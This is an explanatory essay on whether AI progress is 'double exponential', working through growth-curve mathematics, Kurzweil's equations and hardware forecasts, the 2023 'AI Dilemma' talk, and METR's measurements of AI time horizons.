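# Is AI progress double exponential? The claim and the evidence

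## What does "double exponential" mean, and how would it show in data?

Some technologists, campaigners and forecasters say that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is "double exponential", meaning that AI capability grows exponentially and the rate of that growth also grows exponentially. Before today's AI systems existed, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil applied the phrase to computing power. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined it as growth in which "the rate of exponential growth—the exponent—is itself growing exponentially".

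The exact meaning matters because curves that start out alike soon separate. A measure of AI capability that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years. If it starts at that pace but its growth rate doubles every two years, which is double exponential growth, it grows about 120-million-fold. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the formula reaches infinity at the end of the fifth year.

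Taken strictly, the double-exponential claim is that AI progress follows a law by which it keeps speeding up. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly, or more quickly than it did three years ago, bears on the claim but does not establish it, because progress could be fast without having sped up, and any past speed-up could have happened without such a law.

### The growth curves

Linear growth adds a fixed amount in each unit of time. Exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor, as money does at a constant interest rate, so the time the quantity takes to double (its doubling time) stays the same. In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, for example from 1% in one period to 2% in the next, then 4%, then 8%. Doubling times keep shrinking, but the quantity stays finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, doubling times shrink so fast that the formula reaches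 infinity at a finite date. "Superexponential" covers any growth with shrinking doubling times, including double exponential and hyperbolic growth. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

In the formulas below, t is time, e is a constant of about 2.718, and exp(x) is another way of writing e^x.

| Curve | Formula | Percentage growth rate | Doubling time |
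|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Falls | Lengthens |
| Exponential | y = K·e^(rt) | Constant | Constant |
| Double exponential | y = K·exp(B·e^(ct)) | Rises exponentially | Shrinks towards zero but never gets there |
| Hyperbolic | y = K/(T − t) | Rises without limit as date T approaches | Reaches zero at date T |
| Logistic | y = L/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Nearly constant, then falls to zero | Nearly constant, then lengthens until doubling stops |

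The double exponential formula has one exponential inside the exponent of another. Its growth rate at time t is B·c·e^(ct), which is an ordinary exponential. The constant c sets how quickly the growth rate climbs, and if c is zero there is no growth.

A growth rate can rise without rising exponentially, so saying that the rate keeps going up is a weaker claim than saying that growth is double exponential. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. The rate rises by the same amount each month, and the measure follows e^(0.05t²). This eventually exceeds every exponential but grows much more slowly than a double exponential, for which the monthly rates would have to run 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%.

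Ord also describes each curve by a rule that relates the speed of growth, dA/dt, to the level already reached, A. If the speed is proportional to A, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to A raised to any fixed power above 1, even 1.001, growth is hyperbolic. Growth is double exponential if dA/dt = A·log A, which rises faster than A but more slowly than any higher power of A. Double exponential growth therefore occupies a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth, though Ord finds that this range becomes much wider once each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

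Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) offers a simple reason why knowledge might follow a logistic curve. If the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and growth that began exponentially slows. We can't tell where the ceiling is from the early part of the curve alone.

### A worked example

Suppose two quantities start at 2. One doubles every year. The other, y, grows as a double exponential, log₂ y = 2^(t/2), where t is time in years, so its growth rate doubles every two years. The base-2 logarithm of a number, log₂, is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number.

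| Year | Exponential | Its log₂ | Double exponential | Its log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 32 | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7 | 256 | 8 |
| 8 | 512 | 9 | 65,536 | 16 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 11 | 4,294,967,296 | 32 |

The double exponential stays below the other curve for more than five years. Its growth rate becomes the higher of the two at about year 3, but its level takes about two more years to catch up. At year 4 it is still at half the other curve's level, so someone who compared only the totals would expect the wrong curve to end up ahead. "Double exponential" therefore describes how the speed changes, not how large or fast something is, and even a slow process can be double exponential.

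By year 20 the exponential has reached about two million, while the double exponential is a number with 309 digits. No count of anything physical gets that high, so a double exponential can't describe all future time. Ordinary exponentials eventually hit limits too, so this alone is no objection to the claim. As Ord points out for hyperbolic curves, which reach infinity in finite time, a model can be good over a limited period if it fits that period better than equally simple alternatives. The practical question is whether AI is in such a period, and how long it will last.

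### The logarithmic plot

Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the gap from 1 to 10 is as tall as the gap from 10 to 100. Such a chart in effect plots the log₂ columns of the table. The exponential's logarithm goes 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, which is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The double exponential's logarithm goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, which keeps curving upward, just as an ordinary exponential does on a chart with a linear axis. Taking the logarithm a second time gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is a straight line.

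A trend break is a one-time change from one steady growth rate to another. On a log scale, it appears as two straight lines that meet at a corner, though scattered data can make the corner look like a smooth curve. Combining two activities that each grow exponentially can also blur the corner. If one is small and fast-growing and the other is large and slow-growing, their total follows the slow line for years, curves upward as the fast one catches up, and then settles on the fast line. While the total is curving upward, it looks like growth that accelerates by a fixed rule, as double exponential growth does.

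An upward bend in a log plot can last for centuries and still end. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* plots the logarithm of estimated world population, which curves strongly upward from the year 0 to 1970, when annual growth peaked at 2.1%. Growth then slowed, even though an observer in 1970 would have had almost two thousand years of superexponential growth to extrapolate from.

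The shape of the plot also depends on what the vertical axis measures, which is a serious difficulty for AI. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, one that tracks the odds of beating a given opponent. If a program gains 100 Elo points a year, its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year, so its progress can correctly be described as linear in Elo or exponential in odds.

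Test scores add a further complication because they cannot exceed 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 critique of some widely shared charts, discusses GDPval, a test that compares AI systems with human experts. An exponential fitted to the scores, with a doubling time of 237 days, stood at 87% on March 5 and would have passed 100% around April 21. The critique is right that no such curve can continue, but wrong to treat the levelling-off as evidence against exponential improvement in AI. A score with a ceiling must level off even if the underlying ability keeps growing exponentially. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly start at 1 to 8 and double every year. Its yearly scores will be 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%, which follow a logistic curve even though the odds grow exponentially.

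The claim that AI progress is double exponential is incomplete unless it names the quantity that is growing. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, fits eight candidate curves, including an exponential, to four measures of AI capability. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time. The paper uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so an exponential fitted to those figures is a double exponential in hours. Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model estimated from many benchmarks. The paper fits the index without taking a logarithm, so the same curve is only an exponential in the index. Whether to call that growth double exponential depends on whether one regards the index as already logarithmic, like Elo, which one cannot determine from the index alone.

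Growth to infinity at a finite date is less sensitive to this choice. Ord notes that when a quantity grows without bound by some date, its logarithm does too. But the logarithm of a double exponential is only an ordinary exponential.

### How doubling times shrink

Shrinking doubling times are common to all superexponential growth. The pattern in which they shrink is what separates one kind from another.

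In the worked example, the double exponential takes 2 years to double from 2 to 4. The second doubling takes about 14 months and the third takes 10 months. The tenth takes 3.3 months and the twentieth takes 1.7 months. After the first few doublings, the time the nth doubling takes is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the fortieth takes about half as long as the twentieth.

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows very slowly but has no upper limit. The doubling times of a double exponential shrink in roughly the same way as these terms, so their total has no upper limit either, and there is no date at which the quantity becomes infinite.

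If each doubling takes half as long as the one before and the first takes 2 years, the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 4 years. The quantity doubles infinitely many times in that period and reaches infinity at year 4. Ord takes these numbers from a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are speeding up. Shortening each doubling by any other fixed percentage also makes the quantity reach infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the total is 10 years.

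Double exponential growth is easy to confuse with hyperbolic growth, because the doubling time shrinks by a fixed fraction in both. In a double exponential, it shrinks by a fixed fraction per *year*, while in hyperbolic growth it shrinks by a fixed fraction per *doubling*, so the reductions come faster as the doublings get closer together. A forecaster who assumes that "each doubling takes 10% less time than the last" has assumed hyperbolic growth, even if they call it double exponential.

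The two patterns can be almost identical at the start. Solomonoff's doublings take 24, 12 and 6 months, and those in the worked example take 24, 14 and 10. After two doublings the curves are only two months apart, though Solomonoff's reaches infinity at year 4 and the other never does.

Economists met the same ambiguity in hyperinflation, one of the few areas where double exponentials have been fitted to real data. In *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou re-examined price data from seven countries, including Germany in the early 1920s and Hungary in 1945–46. Mizuno and colleagues had earlier fitted those prices with a double exponential. They proposed that people expected the growth rate of prices to rise by a constant multiple at each step, which is the definition of a double exponential, and that these expectations drove the actual increases.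 Sornette and his co-authors changed the assumption about expectations slightly and obtained a formula that reaches infinity at a finite date. It agreed very well with the data for Germany, Hungary, Peru and Bolivia. They conclude that the two curves are hard to tell apart until very close to that date, and governments usually intervene before then.

### Looser uses of the phrase

Much talk of a "double exponential" in AI has little to do with the formula. In their 2023 talk "The AI Dilemma", Harris and Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, used the phrase both for AI that produces its own training data and for news arriving so fast that people missed important developments unless they checked Twitter a couple of times a day. The second use means "very fast", which could also describe an ordinary exponential with a short doubling time.

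People also sometimes use the term loosely when several inputs to AI grow exponentially at once, describing the result as one exponential on top of another. Suppose that each year the computing power used for training grows fourfold and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as productive. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows twelvefold each year, with a fixed doubling time of a little over three months. The product is still an ordinary exponential, only faster, because e^(at) times e^(bt) is e^((a+b)t). A double exponential requires one of them to drive the growth *rate* of the other. Kurzweil's own derivation does have that form, since in it growing resources speed up the rate at which knowledge accumulates.

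People also say "double exponential" when they mean that progress has recently sped up. The strict claim can be false even if the evidence for a speed-up is excellent. For example, if the growth rate of some measure tripled in 2024 and then held steady, AI progress would have accelerated, but a forecast of ever-shorter doubling times would be wrong.

The remaining loose sense is that AI now helps to improve AI. This is a cause of progress that is compatible with almost any growth curve. In Ord's equations, feedback that weakens as the level rises can produce growth slower than exponential: if the speed of improvement is proportional to the square root of the level, the level grows only as the square of time. Somewhat stronger feedback gives an exponential, and even stronger feedback gives a double exponential or a hyperbola. AI assistance might also make research ten times faster in a single,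 permanent step. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress, with enormous consequences, but the shape of the curve would stay the same.

### What the strict claim predicts

Strictly understood, the claim makes a demanding but testable prediction that doubling times will keep shrinking by the same percentage each year for as long as the law holds. Suppose a measure of AI capability had a doubling time of eight months at year zero and four months at year two. Under a double exponential, the doubling time will be two months at year four and one month at year six. If the change was a trend break, it will still be four months at year four. If the growth rate is rising by equal steps, as in Ord's example of 10%, 20% and 30%, it will be about 2.7 months at year four. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls in a straight line, so it will reach zero at year four, when the formula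 will give an infinite value.

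## Where did the claim come from, and on what evidence?

Kurzweil made the claim about computer hardware. By 2001 he had equations for it and a curve fitted to a century of machines. Harris and Raskin brought the phrase "double exponential" into the public debate about AI in 2023. They listed recent research results as evidence but did not fit a curve. Kurzweil's version is easier to test because he made numerical predictions for today's hardware, which have turned out to be hundreds of times too high.

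### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, begins with a feedback loop in which each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* expresses this loop as equations about two quantities that change with time, t. V is the computing power, in calculations per second, that a fixed sum of money buys. W is the world's stock of knowledge about how to build computers.

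Kurzweil assumes that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), so V = c₁W. He also assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = c₂V, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Combining the two gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level. With these two assumptions alone, computers that help design better computers produce only ordinary exponential growth.

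The second exponential comes from money. Kurzweil adds N, the resources that society devotes to computation, and assumes that N itself grows exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V, which gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t) · W.

The growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂N, the factor multiplying W on the right-hand side. It rises exponentially because N does. The solution is W = W₀ · exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t)), which is a double exponential. V is proportional to W, so it also grows double exponentially.

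The assumption to worry about is that the growth rate is strictly proportional to N. If society doubles what it spends on computing, progress in computing has to run at twice the percentage rate, however much has already been invented. The equations leave no room for duplicated effort or for ideas that get harder to find. Kurzweil calls his model conservative, on the ground that innovations such as a better circuit design and a faster algorithm multiply each other's effects. That is a fair defence of V = c₁W, but it doesn't help with N. (Modern models of AI research put a number on these diminishing returns.)

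The 2001 essay makes the same assumptions but gives a different solution, V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which Kurzweil labels a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to a constant raised to the power t² and is not a double exponential. Its growth rate rises by equal steps, as in Ord's example of 10%, 20% and 30%. The 2005 appendix gives the right solution. In the shorter *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil illustrates the second level of growth with chips, which double in power every year for the same cost while the number manufactured also grows exponentially. Total computing power is the product of the two, which is still an ordinary exponential.

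Kurzweil also gives a derivation that doesn't involve money. He reasons that each user of a network gains in proportion to the logarithm of its size, so a network of n users is worth about n·log n. He adds a term of this form to the growth of knowledge (W) to get dW/dt = W + W·ln W, which also produces a double exponential. But he shows that if dW/dt = W^a, for any a above 1, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. He sets this possibility aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because "the trends to date match a double exponential process". Since the equations allow several curves, his choice of a double exponential rests largely on the data.

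### The twentieth-century data

For the 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic chart he expected a straight line and got one that curved upward. By his reckoning, the speed that a dollar bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He summarised the data with this formula, in which S is calculations per second per $1,000:

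S = 10^(6.00 · (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

It gives the following values.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14.5 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 10.9 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10.5 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.9 months |

The entries include two of Kurzweil's best-known dates, 2023 and 2049. He estimated the capacity of one human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that of all human brains at about 10²⁶. By his projection, $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain in 2023 and of all human brains in 2049.

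Growth accelerates very slowly in this formula. The fraction 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, so the growth rate multiplies by 3.4 per century and doubles every 57 years. The doubling time shrinks by about 12% per decade. Kurzweil himself writes that the growth rate "is growing slowly, but nonetheless exponentially". Even if the law had held perfectly, it would not be a precedent for doubling times that halve within a few years.

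The formula also fits badly with the derivation. If the growth rate is proportional to N, the amount spent on computation, and it rose 3.4-fold in a century, then N must have risen 3.4-fold too, or about 1.2% a year. Kurzweil put spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. That implies spending of almost $300 billion in 1905, when the industry made mechanical calculators and punched-card tabulators. Spending must have grown far faster than 1.2% a year, so the growth rate rose much less with spending than the equations require.

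The upward bend in the historical data is real, though. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, looked for it in six other series, covering data storage, bandwidth and the speed of computation, with and without adjusting for cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting machines and allowed for the tendency of neighbouring points to err in the same direction. In all six series, doubling times had shrunk and they could reject a plain exponential.

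Nagy and his colleagues then compared three curves that could describe the bend: hyperbolic growth, a trend break and Kurzweil's double exponential. The double exponential came third, but they describe the race as very close, and the differences were too small to rank the curves with confidence. The economist William Nordhaus had already interpreted his own figures as showing a single break around the Second World War. Computing certainly sped up during the twentieth century, but a century of data couldn't establish that it followed a double exponential. Nagy and his colleagues took their figures from a database that two other researchers had published in 2006, so the data don't cover what happened afterwards.

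### The curve against today's chips

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* has the best current figures for the price of computing. It divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. This unit weights each operation by the length of the numbers in it, so one 16-bit multiplication counts as 16. $1,000 therefore bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second at 16 bits, or 1.8 × 10¹⁴ at 8 bits. Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for 2026, which is between 600 and 1,300 times as much.

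Adjustments can narrow the gap but not close it. Counting every bit-operation as a full calculation, which is very generous, still leaves the formula almost 80 times too high. Google's TPU v6e, the best value of the chips that Epoch AI lists, is 2.6 times better than the average. Converting Kurzweil's older dollars into today's changes the result by less than a factor of two. Other adjustments would widen the gap, because the prices cover only the chip or its module, not the rest of the server, and the performance is the theoretical peak. Kurzweil also built in a discount by assuming that, from 2000 on, the calculations would be of the kind neural networks need, which he expected to cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones. AI chips specialise in those calculations, so the measured figures already include whatever discount engineers have achieved.

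Kurzweil's curve reaches today's 16-bit figure in 2016, so hardware is nearly a decade behind it, and at current rates the gap grows every year.

The doubling time matters more than the level for the double-exponential claim, since a forecast could start too high and still be right about how growth speeds up. Kurzweil's formula has price-performance doubling every 10.5 months in 2026, or growing by about 120% a year. Epoch AI finds growth of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the graphics processors (GPUs) that NVIDIA sold for data centres from the mid-2000s to 2025, and finds that performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% for 32-bit. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.46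 years for GPUs in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

In *Trends in the cost of computing*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, interprets Nordhaus's data as showing a tenfold improvement about every four years in the 1980s and 1990s. That is one doubling about every 1.2 years, the same rate Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000.

| Period | Source | Doubling time of performance per dollar |
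|---|---|---|
| 1980s and 1990s | AI Impacts, from Nordhaus | 1.2 years |
| Mid-2000s to 2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2.0 years |
| Mid-2000s to 2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI, all AI chips sold | 1.7 years |
| 2026 | Kurzweil's formula | 0.9 years |

These rows mix different kinds of machine and different ways of counting, so small differences between them mean little. But if the law held, doubling times would have fallen by about a quarter since 2000, and every doubling time measured since the mid-2000s is well above the figure for the 1990s. On this evidence, the acceleration of the twentieth century didn't continue into the twenty-first.

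The data don't clearly show a new acceleration since 2023, because the older 16-bit rate of 40.8% is well within the interval around Epoch AI's 49%. The rate over nine years is also similar. NVIDIA's GB300, on sale since 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 was in 2016, which again makes one doubling every 1.7 years. Progress within the recent period has been uneven. Chips bought in 2024 were on average 23% better value than those bought in 2023, while chips bought in 2025 were 91% better value than those bought in 2024. The larger gain came when buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of NVIDIA chips, after a year and a half in which value for money had barely improved, so those two percentages alone could be mistaken for a double exponential.

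The recent boom is also relevant to Kurzweil's assumption about N. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the growth rate of price-performance were proportional to spending, that rate would now be many times what it was before the boom.

A defender of Kurzweil could reply that he expected individual technologies to level off and new ones to take over. He wrote in 2001 that transistors on flat chips would stop shrinking by 2019 and that a new approach would follow. Something like this did happen. Much of NVIDIA's 16-bit performance comes from specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, which the company introduced in 2017, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the raw speed of each year's best GPU has grown by 68.7% a year. That is still slightly slower than the growth of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, and higher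 prices offset part of the gain. The succession of technologies has kept growth exponential without increasing its rate.

Kurzweil's own later figures also show slower growth than his formula gives. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, he says that price-performance doubles "about every sixteen months", whereas his earlier work said every year. The book puts the total gain since 2005 at about 11,200-fold after inflation, while his formula gives about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. He now describes the price-performance of computing since 1939 as long-term exponential growth that makes "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic chart, which is what a plain exponential looks like. He adds that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", his term for a transformation of human life around 2045. But *Halfway to the Singularity*, a 2025 essay for the twentieth anniversary of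 his 2005 book, finds from his own data that in 2023 $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the computation he had predicted.

The main text of the 2005 book is more cautious than the formula in its appendix. It predicts that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, several years later than the formula does, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Even this now looks optimistic, because at 49% growth a year, $1,000 would not buy that many 8-bit operations per second until the early 2040s.

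AI progress has not depended only on cheaper chips, because companies have also bought many more of them. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year. Most of the increase therefore came from larger budgets and longer training runs. Kurzweil's curve failed to predict the price of computing, but the capability of AI could in principle have followed a different curve.

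Kurzweil's law covers more than computers. He wrote in 2001 that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. This wider claim is hard to test because progress has no agreed unit. *Halfway to the Singularity* uses American productivity, which grew by 112% between 1950 and 1984 and by 73% between 1985 and 2019. This slowdown counts against the claim but doesn't rule it out, because productivity can lag behind invention by many years.

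### "The AI Dilemma"

Harris and Raskin gave their talk on March 9, 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Their organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, reports on its web page *The AI Dilemma* that the talk has since had 3.6 million views, and credits it with reaching policymakers. Partway through the talk, Raskin tells the audience that everything so far has been on an exponential curve, and that AI which strengthens itself "is going to get us into a double exponential curve". A few minutes after this forecast, he describes what it feels like "to live in the double exponential", as if it had already arrived. They present most of their evidence between these two remarks.

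**Models that write their own training data.** Raskin describes a model that generates text, identifies which text improves its performance, and trains on that. His account matches a 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues at Google, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They had a model write many worked answers to each question, kept the answers on which most attempts agreed, and trained the model on those. Its score on a test of school mathematics rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. This is a feedback loop, but the result only compares scores before and after training. Learning about the growth curve would require repeating the process many times to see whether the gains got larger or smaller.

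The talk cites a model that makes 25% of programs run 2.5 times faster. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Madaan et al., 2023) reported these figures after training models on changes that programmers had made to speed up their solutions to programming exercises. Raskin concedes that the method "hasn't yet fully been applied to itself". If all the programs took equally long to begin with, speeding up a quarter of them by 2.5 times would cut the total running time by only 15%. Once a program runs efficiently, there is also little left to speed up the next time.

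**Whisper.** OpenAI released this speech-recognition system in 2022, and Raskin told the audience that the company built it to turn YouTube videos, podcasts and radio into more text for training. He was at least partly right about its use. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos and had trained GPT-4 on the results. In this case one AI system does supply training data for another, but the supply of recorded speech is finite, and a company can transcribe it only once.

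These three items are the basis for Harris and Raskin's slogan that nuclear weapons don't make stronger nuclear weapons, "but AI makes stronger AI". The slogan resembles Kurzweil's first pair of equations, in which computers help to build better computers and progress is an ordinary exponential. He had to add growing resources to get a double exponential. The shape of the curve depends on how strong the feedback loop is, which Harris and Raskin don't measure in their talk.

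In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organized a contest in which professional forecasters competed for $30,000 in prizes by predicting AI test scores. They expected AI to reach 52% on a set of competition mathematics problems in four years. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, less than a year after the forecast. Harris takes the forecasters' error as a sign that even people who watch "the double exponential curves" underestimate them.

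Progress was much faster than the forecasters expected, since they were wrong by a factor of four. But this can't show whether progress was speeding up, because they could have made the same error by underestimating the rate of a steady exponential or by failing to predict a single leap. This was also only one of several questions, and progress was slower than forecast on another, about how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

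Raskin shows a chart with a line for human ability and a set of curves for different tests. He says AI took about 20 years to reach human level on the earliest tests, but by 2020 it was passing new ones about as fast as researchers could create them. *Dynabench* (Kiela et al., 2021) includes a well-known chart of this kind. Raskin's chart comes closer than anything else in the talk to measuring a changing rate, because it compares speeds at different dates.

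How long a test lasts depends on how far AI is from human level when the test appears. Suppose AI's ability doubles every two years. A test that requires about 1,000 times AI's current ability will last about 20 years, because 1,000 is about ten doublings, while a test that requires twice the current ability will last two years. As AI approaches human level across many skills, new tests with a human-level pass mark will tend to be short-lived, so the chart will show tests being passed sooner and sooner even if the underlying ability isn't accelerating. More researchers and more money for each test would have a similar effect. We would therefore expect to see such a chart under either an ordinary exponential or a double exponential.

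The talk gives dated figures for one ability, theory of mind, which is the capacity to work out what someone else is thinking. The speakers don't connect these figures with the double exponential. They say that OpenAI's models reached the level of a four-year-old in 2020, a seven-year-old in January 2022 and almost a nine-year-old that November. GPT-3 came out in the middle of 2020, so the level rose by roughly two years of age per calendar year in both intervals. Taken at face value, that is a steady pace, though a child's age is a poor scale for measuring a language model.

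Three of the items describe feedback, one measures how wrong some forecasters were, and the benchmark chart compares speeds on tests that are not comparable. None measures a growth rate on the same scale at two dates. Harris and Raskin had good reason to say in March 2023 that AI was moving fast and beginning to contribute to its own development, but they had not shown that its doubling time was shrinking, let alone shrinking in a regular pattern.

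### The phrase since 2023

The people who made the claim famous now tend to word it more modestly. The Center for Humane Technology's page looking back on the talk attributes the danger to "exponential capability growth outpacing our ability to steer it", without the "double". Kurzweil's sequel shows the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is plain exponential growth. Steve Jurvetson, an investor who has long republished and extended Kurzweil's chart, writes in *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) that broad capabilities such as computation tend "to follow a pure exponential", made up of S-curves for individual technologies.

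The idea that doubling times shrink steadily was originally based on how much computing a dollar buys. It no longer depends on that evidence and is now applied to other quantities. Epoch AI's 2026 study of acceleration, for example, fits its curves to what AI models can do.

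## Are AI time horizons doubling faster and faster?

The best-known evidence that AI is accelerating comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR measures each model's time horizon. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour has a time horizon of one hour. In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Its figure for November 2026 is a doubling time of 3.6 months.

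Time horizons are therefore growing about twice as fast as they used to. But METR's figures don't clearly show that the doubling time has kept shrinking since 2024, which double exponential growth would require.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that take people from one second to about 30 hours. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the hardest, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores every answer.

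METR times people with relevant skills as they attempt the tasks. It used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The professionals who attempted the longer tasks had about five years' experience on average, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average suited to values that vary widely (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

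AI models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, using software that lets them run commands on a computer and see the results. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, an attempt succeeds if it reaches a threshold based on human performance.

For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length:

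p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. METR picks the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In terms of odds, the same formula simplifies to p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and 59 divided by 15 is also about 4, so β was close to 1. The model's odds of success were therefore roughly its 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. They were about even for a one-hour task, 4 to 1 for a 15-minute task, and 1 to 4 for a four-hour task.

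The 80% horizon comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't an independent measurement. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) pointed out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it rarely solves, because the improvement flattens the curve. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 213 days and 50% horizons every 212. This agreement is weak confirmation of the trend, because the formula makes both horizons grow at about the same rate whenever the curve's slope, β, stays about the same from one model to the next.

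A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR's web page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

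METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the whole calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. Each fit gives only one doubling time, so we have to compare fits over different periods to see whether it has changed.

### The doubling times METR has published

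The March 2025 study estimated a doubling time of 212 days (95% confidence interval: 171 to 249) for models released between 2019 and early 2025. Progress may have been speeding up toward the end of that period. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, and the two most recent leading models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were above the long-run trend.

Kwa and colleagues treated this hint cautiously, with some reason. Their earlier exploratory work covered only nine models, two of them from 2023, and leaving out those two cut the estimated doubling time from about six months to about three. They then wrote 66 very short tasks to measure models as old as GPT-2, from 2019. Over this longer record, time horizons grew at almost the same pace as they did for models from 2023 onward, whose horizons doubled every 191 days on the original, longer tasks. At that point the data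 were compatible with six years of steady exponential growth and a temporary speedup at the end.

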